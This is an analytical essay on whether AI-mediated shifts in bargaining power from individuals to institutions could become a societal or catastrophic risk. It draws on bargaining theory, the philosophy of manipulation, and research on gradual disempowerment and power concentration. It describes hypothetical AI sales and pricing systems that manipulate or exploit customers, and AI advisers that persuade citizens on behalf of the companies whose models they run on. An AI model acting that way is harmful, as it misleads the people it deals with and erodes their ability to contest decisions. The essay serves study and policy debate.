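# Could AI-mediated power gaps between individuals and institutions become a societal or catastrophic risk?

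## What bargaining power is, and what would make its loss a catastrophic risk

Bargaining power is the ability to get a larger share of the total value a transaction has for both sides. Economists study it in house sales, wage talks and treaties. It matters just as much when a person deals with an institution, meaning an organisation that deals with many individuals on terms it largely sets, such as a shop, an employer, an insurer or a benefits agency. Many institutions now use AI systems to deal with the public, and those systems may have more information than the person on the other side, argue better and handle far more cases at once. Judging whether this could shift bargaining power far enough to endanger a society, or worse, first requires clear definitions.

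When a home insurance policy is due for renewal, the insurer sends the customer a new price, and she pays, complains or looks elsewhere. The insurer could use an AI system to estimate the largest rise she will accept before leaving and set her price there, which is called personalised pricing, or surveillance pricing by its critics. The system could also choose the wording of the letter, take her call at any hour if she rings to complain, and decide whether she gets a discount. The customer could use an AI system to read the policy, compare it with rival offers and draft her complaint. She could also leave the whole renewal to a personal agent, an AI system that searches, negotiates, complains or buys on an individual's behalf. The relationship between customer and insurer becomes AI-mediated once an AI system sets terms, gives advice, persuades, decides or negotiates for at least one side.

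### Power to do things and power over people

A good assistant lets a customer do more than she could before, but it doesn't necessarily reduce her insurer's hold over her. Political theorists distinguish between "power to" and "power over". Power to is a person's capacity to get what she wants. Power over is a relation between two parties, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) gives Robert Dahl's formula for it: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. Some theorists treat power over as one kind of power to, the capacity to impose one's will. Others think the two concepts have little in common beyond the word "power".

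*Automatic Authorities* (Lazar 2024) applies the distinction to AI and concentrates on "power over". Lazar describes three ways of exercising it: acting directly on a person's interests (for example, through insurance pricing), changing her options, and shaping what she believes and wants. He also grants that large language models might greatly empower people who cannot afford professional expertise, which is a gain in "power to". Both can happen in the same renewal if the customer gets a useful assistant but the insurer gets a better one. She can then do more than before but ends up with a smaller share of the gain.

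CORE Econ's *Glossary*, part of a free economics textbook, defines bargaining power as an advantage in securing a larger share of the economic rents that an interaction makes possible. Rents are whatever each side gets beyond what it would have had without the deal.

### One sale, several prices

An item costs the seller $60 and is worth $100 to the buyer. These are their reservation prices, the least the seller would accept and the most the buyer would pay. The $40 difference is the surplus, and the price determines how it is split. Any price in between leaves both better off, so both want a deal and disagree only about the price. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, uses the example of a house that the owner values at £50,000 and the buyer at £70,000, and reasons that two equally impatient people would probably settle at £60,000. The same equal split would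 price the item at $80. The price changes with the circumstances as follows.

| Situation | Price | Buyer's true gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | $80 | $20 | $20 |
| Seller knows the buyer's limit and makes a final offer | just under $100 | almost nothing | almost $40 |
| Equal split, with a rival offer at $85 | $72.50 | $27.50 | $12.50 |
| Final offer, with a rival offer at $85 | just under $85 | just over $15 | almost $25 |
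| Equal split, but the buyer wrongly believes the item is worth $120 | $90 | $10 | $30 |
| Final offer, with the same false belief | just under $120 | a loss of almost $20 | almost $60 |

The price jumps to almost $100 only if the seller knows the buyer's limit and can also name a price and refuse to negotiate further. Knowing the limit may change little if the seller can't make a final offer, since the equal split at $80 already assumes that each side knows the other's limit.

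The power to make a final offer is also worth less to a seller that doesn't know how much each customer would pay. Suppose an item costs the seller $60, and the seller knows only that customers value it at anything from $60 to $100, with all values equally likely. If it must post one price for everybody, its best choice is $80. Half of the customers buy, and one who values the item at $100 gains $20. The other half leave, although they would have paid more than the item costs the seller. If the seller has an information advantage and can tell each customer's limit, it can charge each of them a price close to that limit. It then sells to all of them and leaves them almost none of the gain. Its average profit per customer doubles from $10 to $20. Half of the extra $10 is money that customers would have kept under the single price, and the other half comes from sales that would not have happened.

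An outside option is what a party gets if it walks away. With a rival offer at $85, walking away is worth $15 to the buyer, so only $25 of the $40 surplus depends on this particular seller. Splitting that $25 equally gives her $12.50 on top of her $15, so the price is $72.50. Muthoo derives this rule for talks that could break down at any moment: each side counts what it would have after a breakdown, and the two bargain over the rest. Without that risk, if only the buyer's own decision could end the talks, the price might stay at $80, because her threat to pay $85 elsewhere would not be credible.

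The rival matters more when the seller makes final offers, because it lowers the price by about $15 instead of $7.50. CORE Econ's *Changing the rules* gives a starker example. A polluting firm makes the offer, and its worker could have a quality of life of 50 by leaving town. The firm gives her 51 and keeps nearly everything else. If leaving were worth 80 to her, the firm would have to give her 81. A government could raise that value with free training or better unemployment insurance, and a powerful job search engine on the worker's phone would also help. Employers can also lower it, for instance by agreeing with a firm in the next town that both will pay less.

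Persuasive advantage means being better able to change the other side's beliefs or choices than they are to change yours. If a sales system convinces a buyer that an item worth $100 to her is worth $120, the two sides evenly split an apparent surplus of $60. She pays $90 and gains $10, where she would have gained $20. An information advantage alone can reduce her gain only to what she would get by walking away, but a false belief can lead her to accept a deal that leaves her worse off than no deal. Damage to her outside option instead lowers the point at which she would walk away.

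The price also depends on how much each side loses by continuing to haggle. In Muthoo's example, a buyer who desperately needs a house pays £69,000 to an owner who is in no hurry to sell. He also mentions that Britain's Coal Board, under Margaret Thatcher, stockpiled a year's worth of coal to outlast the miners' union. An insurer whose system can take ten thousand calls at once spends almost nothing on another hour of argument, while the customer loses her evening. A personal agent would reduce the time she loses, but it would not help her if she needs cover by tomorrow.

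### Deals that fail because nobody knows enough

Private information can also destroy the gain that the two sides are bargaining over. A buyer who hides her limit will act as if the item were worth less to her than it is, and a seller will act as if it cost more. Sometimes both exaggerate so much that a worthwhile sale falls through. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining procedure can complete every worthwhile deal unless it forces somebody to take part at an expected loss or an outsider subsidises it. Their proof assumes that each side knows only its own value, that the two values are independent, and that their possible ranges overlap.

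This is because a buyer who values the item highly will say so only if she does at least as well as she would by pretending to value it less. Likewise, a seller with low costs will admit them only if he does at least as well as he would by claiming higher ones. The gains needed to keep both sides honest add up to more than the trades are worth.

Suppose the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $100. The best available procedure completes only deals in which the value exceeds the cost by at least $25. One way to achieve this is for both sides to name a price simultaneously and trade at the average if the buyer's price is higher. A buyer who values the item at $80 will offer about $62, and a seller whose cost is $60 will ask for $65, so they won't trade, even though a deal would have left them $20 better off in total. Across all possible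 pairs, about 44 percent of worthwhile deals fail, but these are the ones with the smallest gains, so only about 16 percent of the total gain is lost.

The theorem has limits. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which each side can have only two possible values and a single fixed price allows every worthwhile deal. McAfee's *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (2007) showed that a fixed price loses at most half of the possible gains when the seller's median cost lies below the buyer's median value. Economists still treat the theorem as basic. Figueroa's *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (2026) starts from it to study negotiations over patents, wages and treaties.

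*When Less Information is Good for Efficiency* notes that if a seller can observe what the item is worth to the buyer, trade between them immediately becomes efficient. An insurer that uses AI to learn a lot about its customers' circumstances may therefore cover people it would otherwise have priced out. This weakens the objection that such systems are wasteful. Critics have a better case when they object to who receives the gain and to what else an institution can do with what it knows.

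### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

The buyer might have been right that the item was worth $120. If the sales system had pointed out a feature she had overlooked, worth $20 to her, she would still have paid $90 and would have gained $30. The price is the same in both cases, so somebody who sees only prices cannot tell whether the system informed her or fooled her.

Philosophers distinguish kinds of influence by how they work. Rational persuasion gives a person reasons. Coercion, as Kiener defines it in *Coercion*, uses force or threats to control what she does. Manipulation is neither, and Noggle counts it as a separate form of power in *Manipulation in politics* (2021). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes Joseph Raz's view that manipulation does not interfere with a person's options but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions".

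Beyond that, accounts of manipulation differ. One defines it as hidden influence, which the person is unaware of and could not easily notice. On this account, a renewal letter would be manipulative if the insurer's system chose the wording because it had worked on similar customers, and the customer had no way of finding that out. This account has trouble with nagging and guilt trips, which everybody notices. A second account defines manipulation as trickery, so the letter would be manipulative if it left her with a false belief or a fear out of proportion to the facts. A third defines it as pressure short of coercion, which would include a telephone system that keeps her talking until she gives up. *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen, 2025) concludes that philosophy still lacks a general theory of manipulation. An experiment which finds that an AI system changes people's minds therefore doesn't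 by itself establish which kind of influence the system used.

Philosophers of coercion also disagree about how to distinguish threats from offers. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if she refuses, and an offer is a proposal to make her better off if she accepts, so both need a baseline for comparison. Kiener sets out two baselines that Robert Nozick distinguished: what would normally happen and what ought to happen. Suppose an insurer raises every premium each year without good cause, then waives the rise for customers who hand over their driving data. The proposal is an offer if the baseline is the usual yearly rise, but it looks like a threat if the baseline is what customers could fairly expect.

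Kiener also reports David Zimmerman's argument that an offer can coerce if the party making it is actively blocking something better, as when an employer offers a badly paid job and keeps the worker from looking elsewhere. Joel Feinberg went further, arguing that an offer can coerce when refusing it would have unacceptable consequences, even if the party making it did nothing to bring that situation about. On Zimmerman's view, the only insurer in a flood zone doesn't coerce anyone as long as it doesn't block competitors, but on Feinberg's view its offer might still be coercive.

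### From a bad deal to a catastrophe

A societal risk is a risk of widespread harm that a society's ordinary institutions, such as courts, regulators and elections, could still repair. A catastrophic risk is a risk of severe harm to a large share of humanity that is lasting or very hard to reverse, including a lasting loss of power by most people. A distinct risk has its own mechanism, which would remain if the other recognised risks were solved. A risk could be distinct but mild, or catastrophic but wholly a by-product of something else.

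Four tests follow from the definitions, and the first two, scale and severity, are easy to confuse. If AI pricing took an extra $20 a year from each of 50 million households, it would move $1 billion a year from customers to insurers. That is large in scale but low in severity for almost any single household. Lazar measures power by its degree (how much it can do to a person), its scope (how much of her life it reaches) and its concentration (how many people are subject to the same power holders). He argues that a small effect on each person can matter in aggregate, as when a slight push to every voter tips an evenly divided election. Scope matters for severity, because overpaying for insurance can do a customer more harm if similar systems also determine her wages, her loan and her benefits.

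Lazar holds that power over people needs justification even when its holder treats them well, because it places them in an unequal relation. People who accept this will see harm in a society where institutions dictate fair terms that nobody can contest, but people who look only at prices and wages will not. This disagreement affects whether AI-mediated power gaps should count as a catastrophic risk, since the definition of catastrophe includes loss of power as such.

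Reversibility depends on whether people keep the means to undo the harm. A regulator can order refunds for a bad pricing rule within a few years. But if the loss of bargaining power also weakens the regulators, unions, rival firms and voters who would correct the harm, that harm could outlast the systems that caused it.

Asking whether a risk has its own mechanism has a precedent in research on groups of AI systems. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that these groups pose risks of their own because solving the problems of a single system does not necessarily solve those of a group. Agents that each serve their owner faithfully can still come into conflict if the owners' interests diverge. The same reasoning applies to the $60 item. A perfectly obedient sales system, unbiased and secure against hackers, would still charge the buyer almost $100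 if its owner told it to maximise profit, so fixing the software would not be enough. To establish that the risk is distinct, one would also have to show that part of the problem would remain after competition law, privacy law and limits on concentrated power were applied.

There are three positions on whether AI-mediated power gaps could become a societal or catastrophic risk. The first is that AI could shift bargaining power from individuals to institutions in so many dealings at once, and weaken people's means of winning it back so much, that most of humanity would lose power for good. The second is that the shift is a familiar harm of unequal markets and workplaces, or part of risks that already have names, and so doesn't need its own category among catastrophic risks. The third is that AI will strengthen individuals by giving ordinary people the knowledge, patience and negotiating skill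 that only institutions and the rich could afford before.

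## The case that lost bargaining power could become catastrophic

An insurer that overcharges all its customers does widespread harm, but those customers can still sue, vote, switch insurer or buy less cover. People who think that AI-mediated power gaps could end in catastrophe have to explain how such remedies would fail. In its strongest form, their case needs five premises:

1. Institutions gain a lasting advantage over individuals in information and persuasion.
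2. The advantage operates in most important dealings at once, including work, housing, credit, insurance and public benefits.
3. People come to depend on the AI systems through which they deal with institutions.
4. People's labour, custom and consent come to matter less to those in power.
5. People lose the means of reversing the change.

No author discussed below defends all five premises as a single argument. Researchers on AI risk have written a good deal about the last two, but mostly about whole societies rather than a customer and her insurer. The argument also needs all five premises to be true. If each had a 70 percent chance of being true given the ones before it (a figure chosen only for illustration), the chance of all five would be about 17 percent. But a low probability for this argument wouldn't show that people will keep their power, because AI could make their labour and consent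 matter less even if institutions never learned to bargain better.

### Advantage, spread and dependence

An institution keeps its advantage only if the other side's tools stay worse. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* describes how access to the best AI could become unequal, either slowly, as one laboratory or country builds on a lead, or quickly, if AI begins to improve itself in one place. It reports that Nvidia made 83 percent of AI chip sales by value in early 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Although few companies supply AI, an insurer and its customers may well rent the same model from one of them. The insurer's more durable advantage is probably its record of millions of past dealings, which no single customer has.

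The weak point in this argument is the claim that institutions would gain a lasting hold over individuals. *Extreme power concentration*, from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, acknowledges that if AI companies keep competing, consumers will get smarter and smarter models, which could even out differences in ability. Persuasion that wears off within a week would not give institutions a lasting hold either, and only experiments can show how long its effects last.

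Institutions must also gain this advantage in most of a person's important dealings at about the same time, or she could make up in one what she lost in another. This is plausible because the same general-purpose models can price insurance, screen tenants and rank job applicants. But Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, expects AI to spread at different speeds under different political regimes. If one country bans personalised pricing and its neighbour allows it, people in both can compare the results.

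*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on dependence. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, the AI assistant made by Anthropic, where the two lead authors work. The researchers looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, adopt value judgements that weren't their own, or hand important personal decisions over to the assistant. The most common severe problem, the potential for false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In feedback that users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate and severe cases became more frequent, though the mix of users sending feedback may have changed. Users also rated such conversations more highly than average. Some users who sent messages written by the assistant later regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

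These cases clustered in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health, so they are weak evidence about insurers and employers. People can also depend on something without losing power. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone who relies on satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars is not disempowered. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the rules.

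Dependence on an AI assistant weakens a customer's position with her insurer mainly if the assistant favours the insurer and she can't easily replace it. 80,000 Hours describes a similar problem in a fictional scenario about a merger between two AI companies. Citizens ask their AI advisers about the merger, and the advisers, most of which run on those companies' models, argue persuasively that it serves the national interest.

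### When institutions no longer need people

The fourth premise is that institutions will need less from the people they deal with. So far, an insurer that takes advantage of its customers still needs them to have money, and an employer that underpays its workers still needs them to turn up.

Suppose an hour of a worker's time is worth $50 to her employer, and she would accept $20. Splitting the $30 surplus equally gives a wage of $35. Then an AI system becomes able to do the same hour's work for $24. The employer can now gain $26 without her, so only $4 of the surplus depends on her, and splitting that equally gives a wage of $22. If the AI system's price falls below $20, no wage suits both sides and she loses the job. Neither outcome requires the employer to have data about her or skill in argument.

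Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a related argument about whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, for instance by voting, striking and boycotting. The systems also need human labour and thought, so they have to keep people alive, educated and more or less willing to cooperate. The researchers consider the second reason more significant, and easier to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. If AI replaces people in most roles, both reasons weaken, even if each AI system does exactly what its owner asks.

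American consumers account for about 70 percent of spending, and labour has received about 60 percent of national income for over a century. If AI does most of the work, most income no longer goes to workers, so companies have less reason to make what workers want. Firms that insist on human decisions lose out to firms that don't. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which people come to struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run activities outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

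Culture has had a similar safeguard. Beliefs and customs need people to carry them, so those that ruined their followers tended to disappear when the communities failed. AI systems can write, recommend content and hold conversations, so they could spread harmful ideas without that limit, and faster than people learn to resist them. Kulveit and colleagues compare the milder outcome to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose cultures are in some ways more expressive than ever but have little influence in the states around them.

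States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, all of whom can withhold cooperation. AI companies' profits could replace taxes on wages, and automated forces could replace soldiers who might refuse an order. AI systems could also draft laws too complicated for citizens to understand. Elections might continue even though voters could no longer influence the decisions that matter.

Kulveit and colleagues support this with the example of rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI, makes the same comparison and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where average incomes exceed the world average. Those two countries are better evidence that a state can keep people fairly comfortable without giving them much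 say. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one, so oil revenue doesn't always leave citizens with little say.

The weakest part of the fourth premise is its assumption that AI will replace most human work, since new kinds of work have followed earlier waves of automation. 80,000 Hours cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. The same researchers gave a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automated by 2116. The survey predates much of the recent progress, but the gap between the two dates shows how much automation depends on adoption as well as ability.

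### Why the losses might spread and last

Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that a healthy state would repair a failing economy, or that a healthy culture would restrain a bad state. The first is that the influence one system uses to correct another can also do damage. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to influence both public policy and attitudes to smoking.

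Second, a remedy can move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everybody an income, people can still buy food, but they now depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes, so economic leverage shifts from citizens to the state. Third, nobody has to plan any of this. Companies, governments and individuals each have their own reasons to use more AI, even if few of them would choose the combined result.

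Lost bargaining power is catastrophic only if the loss lasts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and there is never again a realistic way to restore it. If a generation lost its power and its grandchildren won it back, that would not qualify.

Stead and Hobbs list ways a loss of bargaining power could become entrenched. Rulers might no longer need the generals and officials who could once have turned on them. A lead in AI might keep growing until no rival could challenge it, and societies might be unable to function without the systems that control them. 80,000 Hours adds that an AI-run government could preserve a dictator's values after his death.

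Disenfranchised groups have won power before, which counts against any claim that a loss of power would be permanent. 80,000 Hours replies that if machines did all economic and military work, people would have no valuable labour to withhold and no force to exert, so strikes and uprisings would achieve little. That reply depends on nearly complete automation. If people still did half the work, a general strike would do great damage. Even Kulveit and colleagues, who see no concrete and plausible plan for stopping the loss of power, believe that people can still intervene.

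### How concentrated power must be to count as extreme

80,000 Hours sets the threshold at the point where a small number of people can make all of the important decisions about the future. Seizing a single government would not be enough, because even the most powerful government does not make all of those decisions today. But seizing one could be a large step towards that point, especially in a country that also led in AI.

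Stead and Hobbs set three conditions. First, AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, which may be economic, political, military or control over what people know. Second, that actor or group must use the power to severely disempower a majority of people. Third, the result must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. The actor or group doesn't have to make every important decision to meet these conditions.

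Suppose ten thousand insurers, landlords and employers each gained some bargaining power, until most people had almost none. This would meet neither definition, because no small group would hold the power the public had lost. It would count as extreme concentration only if the gains went to a few institutions, or to the few companies that supply AI to all the others.

The scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* could happen without such a group. 80,000 Hours says that gradual disempowerment and extreme power concentration overlap heavily but aren't identical. Gradual disempowerment includes cases in which all humans lose power to AI systems. Extreme power concentration leaves at least some humans in charge, and it includes sudden seizures of power.

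### Catastrophe without a decisive moment

Many writers on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or an unrecoverable loss of humanity's potential) have pictured a sudden event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis. She quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines a catastrophe as a single decisive event "rather than any combination of events that is bad ...". On that definition, accumulated small losses would qualify only if they led to such an event.

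Kasirzadeh also proposes an accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions build up and weaken a society's ability to recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage. In her thought experiment, set in 2040, the disruptions are manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and lost trust, economic instability, and rights violations. A cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, and riots spread through societies that manipulated media had already divided. Governments are too busy with crises at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

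She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but most economies recovered from it, so it is poor evidence that such a shock would be irreversible. She also mentions a weaker version of her hypothesis, accumulative catastrophic risk, which would not require the collapse to be existential.

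Overpriced insurance could add to the economic instability and distrust in her scenario, but she doesn't argue that lost bargaining power would cause the collapse. The works differ on whose power is at stake and why losing it would be catastrophic.

| Work | Who loses power | Who or what gains it | What would make the loss catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | Humanity as a whole | AI systems, and economies and states that no longer need people | The loss becomes effectively irreversible |
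| Kasirzadeh | Everybody, through collapse | Nobody in particular | A trigger tips weakened systems into unrecoverable collapse |
| 80,000 Hours | Almost all humans | A small number of people | Those few make all the important decisions |
| Stead and Hobbs | A majority of people | One actor or a small group | Nobody can contest or reverse the result |
| Sharma and colleagues | Individual users of AI assistants | Outside the study | Outside the study, which measures individual conversations |

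Only Sharma and colleagues study individuals one at a time, and they examine users' relationships with an assistant rather than their bargaining with institutions. The other four address broader questions. Stead and Hobbs come closest to discussing bargaining power when they list people's market power and the value of their labour among the things that have given people a stake in society. Lazar writes about institutions' power over individuals, but he mainly asks what could justify it.

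### An illustration

This scenario is an illustration with made-up figures, not a forecast. A household earns $50,000 a year. Over several years, AI pricing raises its annual insurance bill by $300 and its annual rent by $700. Employers can estimate the lowest pay each worker will accept, and they keep the household's wages $1,000 a year lower than they would otherwise be. The household loses $2,000 a year in total, which is painful but not catastrophic. It complains through a free AI assistant, which settles each dispute privately for a small refund. Regulators therefore see few complaints, and courts set few precedents. Unions lose members because every worker now has an individual pay deal.

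AI systems then take over most paid work. The household's wages fall to $10,000, and the government makes up the difference with a payment funded by taxes on a handful of AI companies, which now provide 70 percent of public revenue. The benefits agency starts refusing appeals against its automated decisions, and recipients have no work to withhold in protest.

A party that promises to restore appeals wins an election. The AI companies threaten to move their operations abroad, and the new government gives in because its courts, tax office and benefits system run on the companies' software. Later governments also give in. People still have food, housing and a vote, but they can no longer change the terms on which they live.

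This outcome depends heavily on mass automation and on the government being unable to run its own systems. Without mass automation, households would still supply most of the work and taxes, and the loss of $2,000 a year would remain a serious harm that society could repair. A government that could run its own systems might have resisted the companies' threat. In this story, the money people lost early on matters less than what happened to complaints, precedents and unions, which left people less prepared when automation came.

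### Whether small losses add up

Many small losses may not add up to a large one. They might offset each other, stop growing, or annoy people enough to make them resist. Jedlička raises this objection against both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues. He argues that their scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to form movements and counter-movements, and some to respond to pressure by doing the opposite of what was intended. On this view, the household in the illustration might join a tenants' campaign long before AI took over most jobs. But he also thinks the expectation of advanced AI could itself cause a sharp social break.

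Jedlička's criticism is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice the change and coordinate to stop it. They answer "not necessarily", because companies that gain from automation can spend those gains on shaping policy and public opinion. A country that held back might also fall behind its rivals. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries along a worsening path. But these arguments show only that correction could fail, and none of them measures how strong resistance would be, so Jedlička is right that the outcome remains open.

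*Memetic Capture* (2026) offers another reply, which is that culture shapes the preferences people use to judge it. If AI gradually changed what people wanted, they might never feel a loss and so would have no reason to resist. This is hard to test because people who have lost something without knowing it look much like people who are content. The paper also accepts that people can in principle recognise economic and political losses, so its argument applies poorly to rising premiums and falling wages. It applies better to cases where a sales system has changed what a customer wants.

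Governments might also notice a slow loss of bargaining power and still neglect it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario in which governments keep rescuing industries in visible trouble while people's role in the economy slowly shrinks. The scenario, set in the decades around 2049, is speculative, but the worry that emergencies crowd out slower problems doesn't depend on AI.

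Sharma and colleagues describe how losses could compound for one person. Someone who acts on a false belief ends up in circumstances that reflect it, and makes her next decision from there. They studied single conversations, so they could not observe this over years. A $20 overcharge could compound in the same way. If the customer moves to a rival insurer, the loss stops there and the first insurer has a reason to lower its prices. But if she learns that complaining is useless, the next overcharge will be easier to impose. Whether such losses build up across a society depends on whether they weaken responses like complaining and switching insurers faster than they provoke them.

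## The case that this is a familiar harm or a part of other risks

People who doubt that lost bargaining power belongs among the catastrophic risks usually make two claims. The first is that the harm is old, since insurers had the upper hand over most of their customers long before they had AI. The second is that the risk is real but already covered by the entries for manipulation, inequality and concentrated power on lists of AI risks. Either claim could be true without the other. Slavery was thousands of years old and still a catastrophe for its victims, so a harm's age is a poor guide to its severity. A new danger can also fit under an old heading, as a new virus does under "pandemics".

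### Repeat players and one-shotters

Galanter's 1974 paper *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* is the classic account of the pre-AI form of this harm. It distinguishes repeat players, who have many similar legal disputes and little at stake in any one of them, from one-shotters, who rarely go to court. For example, an insurer is a repeat player, and a customer whose claim it rejects is a one-shotter. The customer's claim is often either too large for her to risk losing or too small to be worth pursuing.

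Galanter lists nine advantages of repeat players, several of which exist before a dispute begins. A repeat player such as an insurer writes the standard contract and keeps records with later disputes in mind. It spreads the cost of its specialists over many cases and gets to know court officials. In one study he cites, a court clerk saw the same creditors so often that he became more receptive to their version of events than to the debtors'. The insurer also has to protect its reputation as a tough opponent, so the other side believes its threats.

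An institution with many cases can also risk losing any one of them, because its wins and losses average out. Suppose a customer claims $10,000 and has an even chance of winning in court. Her claim is worth $5,000 on average, but she can't afford to end up with nothing, so she accepts $3,000. Leaving aside legal costs, an insurer with 1,000 such claims would pay about $5 million if it fought them all and $3 million if it settled them all. It saves $2 million because it has more cases, even without better lawyers or information.

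The remaining advantages concern the rules themselves. A repeat player can lobby for favourable laws. It can also settle cases that might set a bad precedent and fight those it expects to win, so that precedents come to favour it over time. Galanter quotes an account of American car manufacturers who could afford to spend $40,000 of lawyers' time on a dealer dispute they could have settled for $10,000, because the ruling would guide later cases. Experience also teaches a repeat player which rules make a difference in practice, and it can spend money to get the useful ones enforced.

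Galanter called his account speculative and allowed for exceptions. A homeless alcoholic may be in court every month and have none of the advantages he attributed to repeat litigants, while a rich defendant may be there for the first time. His figures fit the theory. In a sample of 7,900 civil cases from three American cities, businesses and public bodies brought almost six in ten, and they won more often than individuals who sued. But they may also have had more money or stronger cases, which could explain the same result. *The Two Motifs of "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead"*, by Epp, separates Galanter's prediction that parties with more resources do better from his explanation of why they do. The difference matters for AI because a cheap AI legal assistant could help a customer a great deal if money is the main cause, but less if the main cause is repetition, since she would still have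 one case at stake against an insurer with thousands.

Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer, in *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?*, call Galanter's article perhaps the most influential in its field. The article's implications for severity are mixed. The inequality Galanter described was stable and existed in a country with working courts and elections, which suggests that a society can live with a large imbalance for a long time without collapsing. But *A Classic at 25*, a reappraisal, argues that the power of the "haves" has relatively little to do with success in court. If so, much of an insurer's power lies in terms that customers never challenge, and court records would understate that power.

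Galanter thought that new rules alone would change little, because one-shotters lack the means to use them. After tenants in Detroit gained new legal defences, landlords still got everything they asked for in 97 percent of cases, and tenants raised the new defences in only 3 percent. He put more hope in turning one-shotters into repeat players through trade unions, tenants' unions and class actions. A class action combines thousands of claims into one, so the company can no longer risk losing some cases to gain more overall. But he also noted that large, scattered groups are hard to organise. People who buy insurance fit that description.

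The AI Now Institute, an advocacy group, recommends much the same remedy for AI. It wants campaigns to focus on prices and wages set by algorithms, partly because warnings about existential risk seem remote from most people's lives. On this view, the harm is serious and political, and organisers are best placed to deal with it.

### Manipulation and surveillance before chatbots

Sellers also exploited customers' psychology before they had AI. *Digital Market Manipulation* (Calo, 2014) starts from a 1999 argument by the legal scholars Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar that companies will profit from people's predictable mistakes. A price of $9.99 is the standard example, because buyers see it as closer to $9 than to $10. Calo describes the effects as pervasive but limited. A customer pays a little extra or buys something on impulse, and regulators mostly leave it alone. It took until 2011 for the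 US Federal Trade Commission to bring its first case over the unfairness of negative-option marketing, which treats a customer's silence as consent to keep charging her.

Calo expected the effects to grow once people did most of their buying through devices that companies had designed. A company could then record everything a customer did, redesign the shop around her and choose when to approach her. He described experiments with "persuasion profiling", in which software learns what kind of pitch works on each person. For example, one shopper sees a toothpaste advertised as a best seller, and another sees it offered "while supplies last".

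The harms he lists are mostly modest. People buy more junk food and cigarettes, pay more for things they would have bought anyway, and waste time trying to avoid the tricks. He concedes that some people might pay less, and that many economists see no inefficiency when a seller merely takes more of the surplus. His remedies are moderate too. Companies could set up internal boards to review their experiments on customers, as universities do for research on people, and large platforms could offer paid versions with more privacy. He has less faith in disclosure, because some studies found that telling people about a manipulation doesn't necessarily weaken it.

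Shoshana Zuboff thinks the harm is much worse. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), she argues that in the early 2000s Google, and then other companies, began to profit from collecting more data about people than they needed to run their services. They used the surplus to predict behaviour and sold the predictions to advertisers and others. She says companies then moved from watching people to steering them, because the most reliable way to predict behaviour is to shape it. Her examples include *Pokémon Go*, in which businesses paid to have players sent to their premises, and insurers that monitor customers' driving and adjust their premiums as they drive.

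In Zuboff's account the harm is old but still large, because she believes it threatens self-government as well as household budgets. She thinks privacy law and competition law would not be enough, since breaking up a surveillance company could simply produce several smaller ones, and she wants laws against the surveillance business itself. Cory Doctorow replied in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020) that she had taken the technology companies' boasts about their powers of persuasion too seriously. He thinks their real power comes from monopoly, so competition law is the right tool. The cause matters because competition would remove most of the harm if Doctorow is right, whereas Zuboff's account implies that a competitive market could still be full of manipulation.

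### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most general case that existing institutions can cope. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies slowly and under human control. They distinguish between new AI methods, the products that use them, and the adoption of those products. Methods may improve within months, but organisations have to change how they work before they benefit. Factories gained little from electricity for decades, until their owners rearranged buildings and workforces around electric motors.

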